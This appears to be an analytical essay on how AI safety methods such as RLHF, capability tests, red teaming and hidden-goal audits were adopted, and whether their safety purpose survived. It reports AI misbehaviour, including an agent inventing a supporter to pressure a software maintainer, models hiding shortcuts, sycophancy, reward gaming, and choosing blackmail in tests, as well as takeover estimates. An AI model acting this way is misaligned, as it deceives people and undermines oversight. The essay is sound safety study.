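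Seven cases cannot show which explanation is right. The capability explanation fits five of them reasonably well, but an explanation that has nothing to do with adoption, and fits each case with a probability of one half, would fit at least five of the seven 23% of the time. Someone who tries five such explanations (say capability, product quality, cost, insiders and regulation) would find at least one that fits that well 72% of the time. These calculations assume that the cases and explanations are independent, but the cases aren't. OpenAI alone accounts for five of the seven first documented uses, so a habit peculiar to that company could look like a general law.

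### Does a negative alignment tax speed adoption?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as its main example of a safety method with a negative tax, meaning that it also makes a model more capable. It argues that the leading developers adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, and probably not because they feared a catastrophe. Such a method could spread even to companies that care little about safety.

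Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) reported that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. If that is generally true, capability and the alignment tax partly overlap as explanations for the lag, since the method improves capabilities only once models are large enough. OpenAI's results were more mixed. It measured an alignment tax on some academic tasks in InstructGPT, but labellers preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3.

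The alignment tax doesn't reliably predict how long a method waits for its first use. Human comparisons improved the product a great deal but still took about seven years to reach production. The tax might better predict how quickly other companies adopt a method after that. Meta and Google both reported using RLHF within about 13 months of ChatGPT's launch, and Google reported using AI feedback nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. But dangerous capability tests also spread quickly, from the GPT-4 system card to written policies at three companies in 14 months, even though they cost money, can delay a release and do nothing for an ordinary customer. Process supervision has no clear record of spreading, although OpenAI claimed it had a negative alignment tax. Interpretability fits the argument better, since customers gain little from it directly and only Anthropic has documented using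 it before a release.

Cost matters as well as performance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human data. AI feedback appeals to them mainly because they would otherwise have to build a labelling operation from scratch.

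A method can also have a low tax because its developers wanted it adopted. OpenAI changed InstructGPT's training to reduce its tax, and Trębacz and colleagues designed their code reviewer for a low "safety tax" because, they wrote, "safety requires adoption". A method that nobody is trying to ship may seem to have a high tax partly because nobody has worked to reduce it.

Commenters on the article raised two objections to the idea of a negative tax. One was that RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, because its judges prefer both, and that rewarding only helpfulness would probably produce a more capable model. InstructGPT's history gives this some support. OpenAI told the labellers producing its training data to put helpfulness first, so the first version to reach customers had little training for harmlessness.

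The other objection is that the same money might improve the model more if spent on ordinary training. If a safety method raises a model's score by five points and ordinary training would raise it by eight, the model ends up three points lower than it could have been. This was probably a weak objection to RLHF in 2022, when RLHF cost so little compared with pre-training. It could matter more for a method as expensive as GPT-Red.

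Critics also reply that if a method improves a product, somebody would have built it anyway. Christiano largely agreed about RLHF. He expected that without the early safety work, companies would have developed it once it mattered commercially, unless cruder methods worked just as well. Independent work by Böhm and colleagues in 2019 supports this. By 2021, two other projects, FLAN and T0, had used academic datasets to teach language models to follow instructions. But OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to both on requests from OpenAI's customers, so FLAN and T0 were not perfect substitutes. Few companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, seem to have built RLHF into a general assistant before ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much longer the method would have taken without alignment researchers.

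The reply is weaker for methods that customers don't notice. A company could sell a chatbot without knowing whether it could acquire money and copy itself. At least until a serious accident, commercial pressure alone would have given developers little reason to invent the dangerous capability tests and audits for hidden goals that safety researchers proposed.

### Ideas without a safety motive

Some parts of RLHF came from outside alignment, and their dates allow a rough comparison. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO dates from 2017, as does the music-generation paper from which OpenAI took the drift penalty. OpenAI used both methods to train ChatGPT, which came out about five years later, in late 2022. Five years is an upper limit, because companies may have used either method in an earlier product. Researchers without a safety motive were publishing on learning from people's preferences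 by 2011, more than a decade before it was used to train a popular chatbot.

These comparisons give no sign that developers held RLHF back because it came from safety research. But they are weak evidence, because all the parts reached users in the same product and had to wait for the same language models.

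## Did the safety rationale survive adoption?

The safety rationale survived better in the methods developers use to test models than in those they use to train them. Developers still cite the risks of more capable systems to justify dangerous capability tests and audits for hidden goals. They mostly justify RLHF and AI feedback by their helpfulness and cost, though Anthropic is a partial exception. The reason developers give for a method does not show whether it protects people.

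### Four tests of survival

A safety rationale can survive adoption in four ways. Developers who use the method may still justify it by pointing to more capable future systems. The product may keep the features that should make the method work on those systems. Developers may check for the failure the proposers wanted to prevent, not only for whether customers like the result. The method may also be able to change a model, or the terms of its release, even when that is inconvenient.

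The ratings in the table are judgements based on what developers have published.

| Method | Stated purpose | Design for future systems | Measurement of the original failure | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Mostly lost | Lost: no documented help for judges | Partial: tests for sycophancy | Strong, in training |
| AI-written critiques | Kept, for nearer risks | Mostly kept, in code review | Weak: mainly usage figures | Advisory |
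| AI feedback | Kept at Anthropic, rare elsewhere | Partial: AI judges, on tasks people could judge | Weak: checks need a known answer | Strong, in training |
| Rewards for reasoning steps | Lost | Partial, for proofs | Kept, by monitoring instead | Strong, in one specialised model |
| Dangerous capability tests | Kept | Partial: developers loosened early limits | Kept | Strong, over safeguards and access |
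| Red teaming by language models | Partial | Kept: attackers improve with the models | Strong for outside attacks, weaker for a model's own conduct | Strong, in training |
| Audits for hidden goals | Kept | Partial: a model might hide from them | Kept | Limited |

### What developers say the methods are for

The founding papers on human comparisons and InstructGPT tied RLHF to long-term safety, but the companies' shorter explanations were more practical. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) collects some of them. OpenAI wrote that it used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Google used it "to further improve Bard", its chatbot. Anthropic's researchers used it to make assistants more helpful and less harmful. None of these statements mentions future systems, but they are too short to reveal much about what the companies' researchers believed.

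DeepSeek is a better test of whether the safety rationale survived because it had no part in the original work. It said it adopted a version of Constitutional AI because no program could check the answers to some questions, whereas Bai and colleagues had wanted a way to supervise systems that might surpass people.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as a way to make language models "easier to use and more effective". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style, and says that industrial practice now has many goals beyond the idea of alignment that motivated RLHF's invention. But the book predicts that this original goal will become more important again as models that flatter their users do more damage.

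Tests for dangerous capabilities have kept their stated purpose partly because they make little sense without it. A company trying only to please its customers would not test whether its chatbot can help build a weapon, but it would still find a reward model useful, even if it had never thought about superhuman AI.

### How "alignment" came to mean helpfulness

The vocabulary changed along with the reasons. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who works on existential risk from AI, "alignment" originally meant the hard technical problem of building an AI system whose goals match yours so closely that you can safely delegate to it.

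A version of this problem became practical with GPT-3. The model could already translate words if a user typed a few examples for it to continue, and alignment techniques got it to use such abilities when asked.

Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. The essay distinguishes this from getting it to *want* to do what people want. For example, a model that mistranslates a word it has never seen is misaligned in the newer sense but not in the older.

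Safety researchers had used their own terms loosely too. According to the same essay, they also used "alignment" as a name for their community and for any technical work on preventing human extinction. *Alignment and safety part one* argues that they adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems such as car crashes.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) brought the term "alignment" closer to products. It argued that most alignment research was either highly specialised or speculative, and proposed training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) quotes "simple and memorable" as a reason for choosing these three qualities. It criticises companies for claiming that RLHF makes their models conform to human values, and calls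 the method "woefully insufficient" for safety.

By the middle of the decade, technical papers could use "alignment" without mentioning danger. *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) divides alignment into following instructions and matching human preferences. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that the word's meaning has varied over time and that researchers now use it more broadly for matching a model's outputs to human expectations, but the book still includes safety as part of the goal.

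Several studies have found that researchers often don't define "alignment". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compared it to a political slogan that everyone can support because nobody has to specify it. They found authors who wanted to align AI with people's standards, wants, motives, intentions, goals or values, and a few who meant preventing catastrophe. *Position* (2024) reports that researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably. But to collect training data, somebody has to turn the term into a question for labellers, and early projects asked which output was better.

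The largest count is in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026). It narrowed 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in a major archive of language technology research to 281 papers about socially desirable AI behaviour. Annotators labelled each paper's goal, and the most common label was "underspecified". In 75 of the papers, alignment meant optimising a model against preferences or similar objectives. These papers mostly used whatever preference data was available and rarely explained why people's ratings should count as the standard.

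Dönmez and Falenska's study is good evidence that usage is mixed, but weaker evidence that it has narrowed, because it did not compare earlier years with later ones. The archive also leaves out much of the research on catastrophic risk. Some researchers were also moving in the opposite direction. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) traced a development from training models to follow instructions towards training them on human values.

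The change in meaning matters most when a company reports progress. If "more aligned" means that labellers liked the answers better, the claim can be true of a model that has only become better at pleasing labellers. The essay on alignment and safety adds that such claims often come without an explanation of how anyone would know whether the model is trustworthy. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the related complaint that training on preferences made alignment "easier to optimize but harder to inspect".

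### Where the four tests disagree

The safety rationale for OpenAI's code reviewer survived adoption, but it is now applied to systems that already exist. At the end of their account of the reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues argue that "safety requires adoption", since a reviewer that nobody uses cannot protect anyone. They write that "This work is not about preparing for a distant future" to introduce their evidence that the reviewer had already found real defects. They then say that as models get better at producing work, their ability to check it must improve as well, so that people stay in control. They also warn that AI-written code may contain severe bugs put there "accidentally or intentionally".

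Measurement is weaker, because the company's figures mostly describe whether programmers find the reviewer useful. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive, for example, but a reviewer could achieve that while missing all deliberate sabotage, since programmers cannot react to a warning they never receive. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no clean direct measurement" of whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

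Human comparisons and AI feedback strongly shape what a model says, but developers check them much less than they check the resulting model. Lambert and colleagues noted in 2023 that reward models, through which people's values enter the system, had rarely been released or rigorously evaluated. The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows the risk, since OpenAI had not told its testers to look for flattery.

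Rewarding reasoning steps has largely disappeared as a method, but developers still pursue part of its aim by reading models' reasoning while trying not to reward it.

Audits for hidden goals have the opposite problem to RLHF. Anthropic states their purpose clearly and looks for the failures that worried the proposers, but the results have mostly led to extra training or a more cautious description of the model. No developer has reported cancelling a release because of an audit. That may be because the audits have found nothing bad enough, so their ability to stop a release remains largely untested. Red teaming has more influence on training, but OpenAI's largest effort, GPT-Red, focuses mainly on outside attackers rather than hidden goals.

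### Do safety scores just track capability?

A developer could also measure the wrong thing and believe that it is making models safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined widely used safety benchmarks for this problem. If models do better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable, a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

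They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then combined the scores into a single capability score, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety benchmark. Without ties, the rank correlation is

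ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the safety benchmark ranks them in the same order as capability except that the second and third change places. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

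| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts; used in scalable oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving replies that users prefer | 0.62 |
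| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Correlations with the computing used in training were similar.

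More capable models tended to win more votes from users and to be more sycophantic. A developer that judged its alignment work by users' votes would see steady progress while sycophancy, one of the failures that alignment researchers feared, got worse. Ren and colleagues also argued that "scalable oversight" increasingly meant step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores, and that work under this name no longer targeted particular safety problems.

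Ren and colleagues compared different models rather than the same model with and without a safety method, so their study cannot show that RLHF contributes nothing. Capability alone does not explain why labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to the much larger GPT-3. But Ren and colleagues did find that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so RLHF may contribute less on that test.

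A high correlation with capability can even be a sign of success. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post accompanying the study, says the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If every developer adopted a method that made stronger models harder to attack, resistance to attack would begin to correlate with capability because the method worked. The researchers also expected some correlations to change as models improved, and they excluded tests that only check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. One reader objected that correlation ignores how much scores vary. A benchmark on which every model scores between 90.0 and 90.4 could correlate perfectly with capability, but the difference would be too small for any company to advertise.

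Later work suggests that the results depend on how researchers score a benchmark and which models they include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. Models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with their overall accuracy, but only 0.16 with how often they recognised harmless records as harmless. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the team had results for only nine models. R-Judge's official score was also misleading, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

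Capability and safety may diverge more as models become agents. When Wang and colleagues compared 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Developers cannot count on general progress to reduce such failures.

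Even a benchmark unrelated to capability can miss important failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks defined in advance. Only two looked for unforeseen risks, including one by Perez and others, who had language models write questions about a model's tendencies. The review also found that 79% mainly reported the share of tests a model passed, which doesn't show how often each danger arises. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. But hateful requests are almost three times as common as self-harm requests in real conversations, so under the method Yu and colleagues propose, users would get harmful answers to them about six times as often.

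### Can a method protect people who have forgotten its purpose?

A safety measure can work even if the people who use it do not know or care why it exists. An automated reviewer that finds a security hole helps whether the model that wrote the code introduced it by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI trained a programming model not to undo users' edits. It did not connect this to earlier research on side effects, but the training protects the edits just as well. DeepSeek gave up step rewards for practical reasons, but this also left its model's reasoning under less pressure to look acceptable.

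On this view, it matters little whether companies share the concerns of the researchers who proposed a method. Companies may keep using it longer for a practical reason than for a distant one. For example, a team under pressure to cut costs is unlikely to remove a reviewer that saves its programmers time. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper accepts Christiano's worry that people may come to associate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive", but rejects the broader idea that work on existential risk is separate from work on present systems.

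This argument is convincing as long as the method stays the same and the danger resembles the one it already handles. The safety reason becomes important when someone wants to change the method, because a developer who doesn't know it may remove a safeguard for convenience. DeepSeek, which had no stated safety reason to leave its model's reasoning alone, added a reward for keeping that reasoning in one language. The effect was probably small, but a developer that relied on the reasoning to detect misbehaviour would have had to weigh the risk. OpenAI did rely on its models' reasoning for this, so it built a system to detect accidental grading of that reasoning.

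## Did early adoption serve or harm the original aim?

RLHF probably both served and harmed its original aim. It made language models easier to sell, which drew money into AI and brought powerful systems closer, most likely by a few days to a few weeks. It also gave safety researchers a working method to build on, though they got less from it than they had hoped. Researchers have argued about RLHF in more detail than about any other adopted method, mainly in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT's launch.

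### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that researchers make little progress on hard problems until somebody has solved the basic ones. In his view, many researchers would not take an interest in RLHF's deeper flaws until doubts about its cost had been overcome, and a working system would show which of the predicted failures really happen. He also thought safety researchers were taking weak arguments too seriously and would learn more by building something.

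He also pointed out that debate and recursive reward modelling reuse RLHF's main part, a reward learned from an overseer whose time is expensive.

As for harm, Christiano expected safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, since few people did it and they were not trying to speed that progress up. He thought other people would have built RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that holding it back might even have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated the models for longer and then rushed to invest. He compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and become less popular.

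In a footnote, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. This fits his estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. The figure excludes the contributions of others who worked on RLHF.

### Habryka's reply

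Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the website where the discussion took place, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

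Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had built ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Another commenter added that it was free. Christiano thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of new investment than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building general AI.

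Those figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF's part in them is roughly

weeks due to ChatGPT × share due to RLHF × share that nobody else would soon have supplied

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Multiplying 12 weeks by one half and by, say, 80% for the last share gives 4.8 weeks. Someone closer to Christiano's view might multiply 2.5 weeks by 20% and 30%, which gives about one day. Apart from Habryka's half, these shares are only illustrative, but they show that the answer depends at least as much on the two shares as on the number of weeks.

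### Would imitation have been good enough?

OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison between text-davinci-002, which learned only by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which had the full method. Christiano thought the difference was modest, based on head-to-head comparisons he had seen. One commenter, who used the models most days, had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. But 002 was also built on a newer pre-trained model, so its tuning cannot explain all of the first improvement. Another commenter had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

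None of these was a controlled test. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries was, and there RLHF clearly beat imitation.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman* (2024), John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, thought that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. Training once on answers that people had written would not have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's own answers over several rounds, which Schulman called "non-trivial". Text-davinci-002 had also relied on human ratings, so companies could probably have managed without reinforcement learning, but not without human feedback.

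Habryka saw a further test in Microsoft's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which was released in February 2023 and gave some users bizarre and hostile answers. Microsoft had apparently used supervised training instead of RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". However, another commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though they had not been through RLHF either. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more training. Sydney is therefore better evidence of the problems with releasing a product too early than of the limits of training by imitation.

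Still, comparisons of typical answers may understate RLHF's value to companies. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent terrible ones, which are what most worry a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. That seems plausible, and it supports Habryka's position.

The chat format is also hard to separate from the training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of teaching slides from 2026, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT easier to use and lists direct, conversational answers among the improvements. The format in turn helped the training. Schulman told Patel that labellers had struggled with the vague task of completing a text helpfully, but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk.

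### Would somebody else have built it soon?

Habryka said that Anthropic was the only other developer focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had also used RLHF to train a research chatbot, Sparrow, by September 2022. But Irving worked on Sparrow after leaving OpenAI, so it isn't the independent example Habryka asked for. Meta and Google followed only after ChatGPT had shown that RLHF was worth the effort.

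Christiano's strongest example of someone who would have built RLHF or something as good anyway was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he argued would have turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to build it. Schulman recalled redirecting his team after GPT-3, which supports part of Christiano's argument, but his account cannot show what the team would have built if colleagues had not already made RLHF work on text.

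According to a summary of a later interview, also titled *John Schulman*, Schulman said that, "with full hindsight", a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If knowledge was the main thing missing, a published demonstration could have saved competitors a lot of time. But his remark was about the whole model, and RLHF was only part of it.

One commenter objected that if others would have built RLHF a few months later anyway, the early work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that it steered companies towards a cleaner method than the alternatives, with a reward they could adjust. He also said it let researchers start on the next problem sooner, so his defence depends on what they did with the extra time.

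Safety researchers did use RLHF in later work. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with it, Anthropic's Constitutional AI starts from a model trained that way, and research on over-optimisation would have had little to measure without reward models. But debate and amplification, the methods Christiano most wanted to reach, are still at the research stage. He conceded that most follow-up work had not gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to need larger models, so safety researchers could have worked on ideas suited to small models while others built RLHF. He found this the most convincing argument that the early work had achieved little. He also thought that any serious harm safety researchers had done came from helping to train language models at all, not from working on RLHF.

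### Does the training hide problems?

RLHF teaches a model to give answers that look good, which can include bad answers. It might therefore hide problems without fixing them and give developers a false sense of security.

In his essay, Christiano replies that researchers who want to see the problem can still train a model without RLHF. They can also train one to please a weak judge and have a stronger judge check its work, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer. As for false security, he doubts that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions and thinks they would more likely have used cruder fixes that hid the same problems.

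Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning supports both sides. The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them, as the critics feared. But Google could detect this because it had a comparable run without the penalty. Christiano's reply works for anyone who can train a second model and thinks to compare the two, but not for customers or most outside testers, who see only the finished product.

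Some critics made the deeper objection that training for reward could give a model its own aim to deceive people. In their view, a model that only predicts text has no such aim, though it might write a liar's words when the context calls for them. Christiano said this distinction felt like "anthropomorphizing or magical thinking", because either kind of model can choose outputs for their effects. He did accept one version of the worry, that a model trained by RLHF may try to get high ratings by whatever means work, including harmful ones.

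### Christiano's warning in 2026

A similar worry was central to the Hinton Lectures, which Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. He began by warning of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) attributes the risk to training that rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and to models learning to game the grading. It also reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

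Christiano's example was a test by Britain's AISI in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer blocked it, the agent invented a supporter to pressure the maintainer. The incident shows a model putting its task ahead of honesty, but it is not clearly a failure of RLHF, because developers now train agents largely on whether they complete tasks, and human comparisons supply only part of the reward.

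The lectures were consistent with Christiano's earlier views. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. In the interview itself, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control. So the research that RLHF was supposed to make possible has not yet produced a method he would rely on.

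Others who worked on these methods have also described their limits. Schulman said in 2024 that higher-stakes uses would require thinking about RLHF "in a much different way". According to *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, Leike made clear while he was still OpenAI's head of alignment that nobody should expect the company's techniques at the time to work on more capable systems.

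*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano now also wants developers to temporarily stop improving their training algorithms, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He thinks fixing it could take six to 12 months. This is consistent with his earlier view that withholding RLHF to slow AI down was unwise, because a few researchers holding back a useful method years in advance would have gained little time, while leading developers pausing together near the point of danger could gain much more.

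The same reasoning affects how much the disputed weeks matter. Christiano argued in 2023 that losing a week did little harm because people were doing so little to reduce the risk in a typical week of 2018. That is right if safety research advances mainly as better models become available to study, since speeding up AI in 2018 then only shortens a period when little safety work was being done. If the research depends more on how much time people have, the week is lost from the end of the available time, when many more people are working on the problem. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would then be a serious loss, even if RLHF accounts for only half of it.

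### Testing and red teaming

The dispute applies less to tests for dangerous capabilities, which do little to make a product more attractive. A reassuring result could still speed up a release that should have waited. But in the best-documented cases, developers responded to worrying results by adding safeguards or restricting access.

Like RLHF, red teaming can make a model easier to sell. GPT-Red protects OpenAI's customers by making agents harder to hijack, but it also gives customers one less reason to keep those agents away from their email and money. Habryka's complaint about RLHF could apply here too, although attacks on such agents would have given companies a strong reason to do this work even without encouragement from safety researchers. Audits for hidden goals do little to help sell a model, so a more relevant criticism is that they could hide problems if developers trained models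 on the audit scores.
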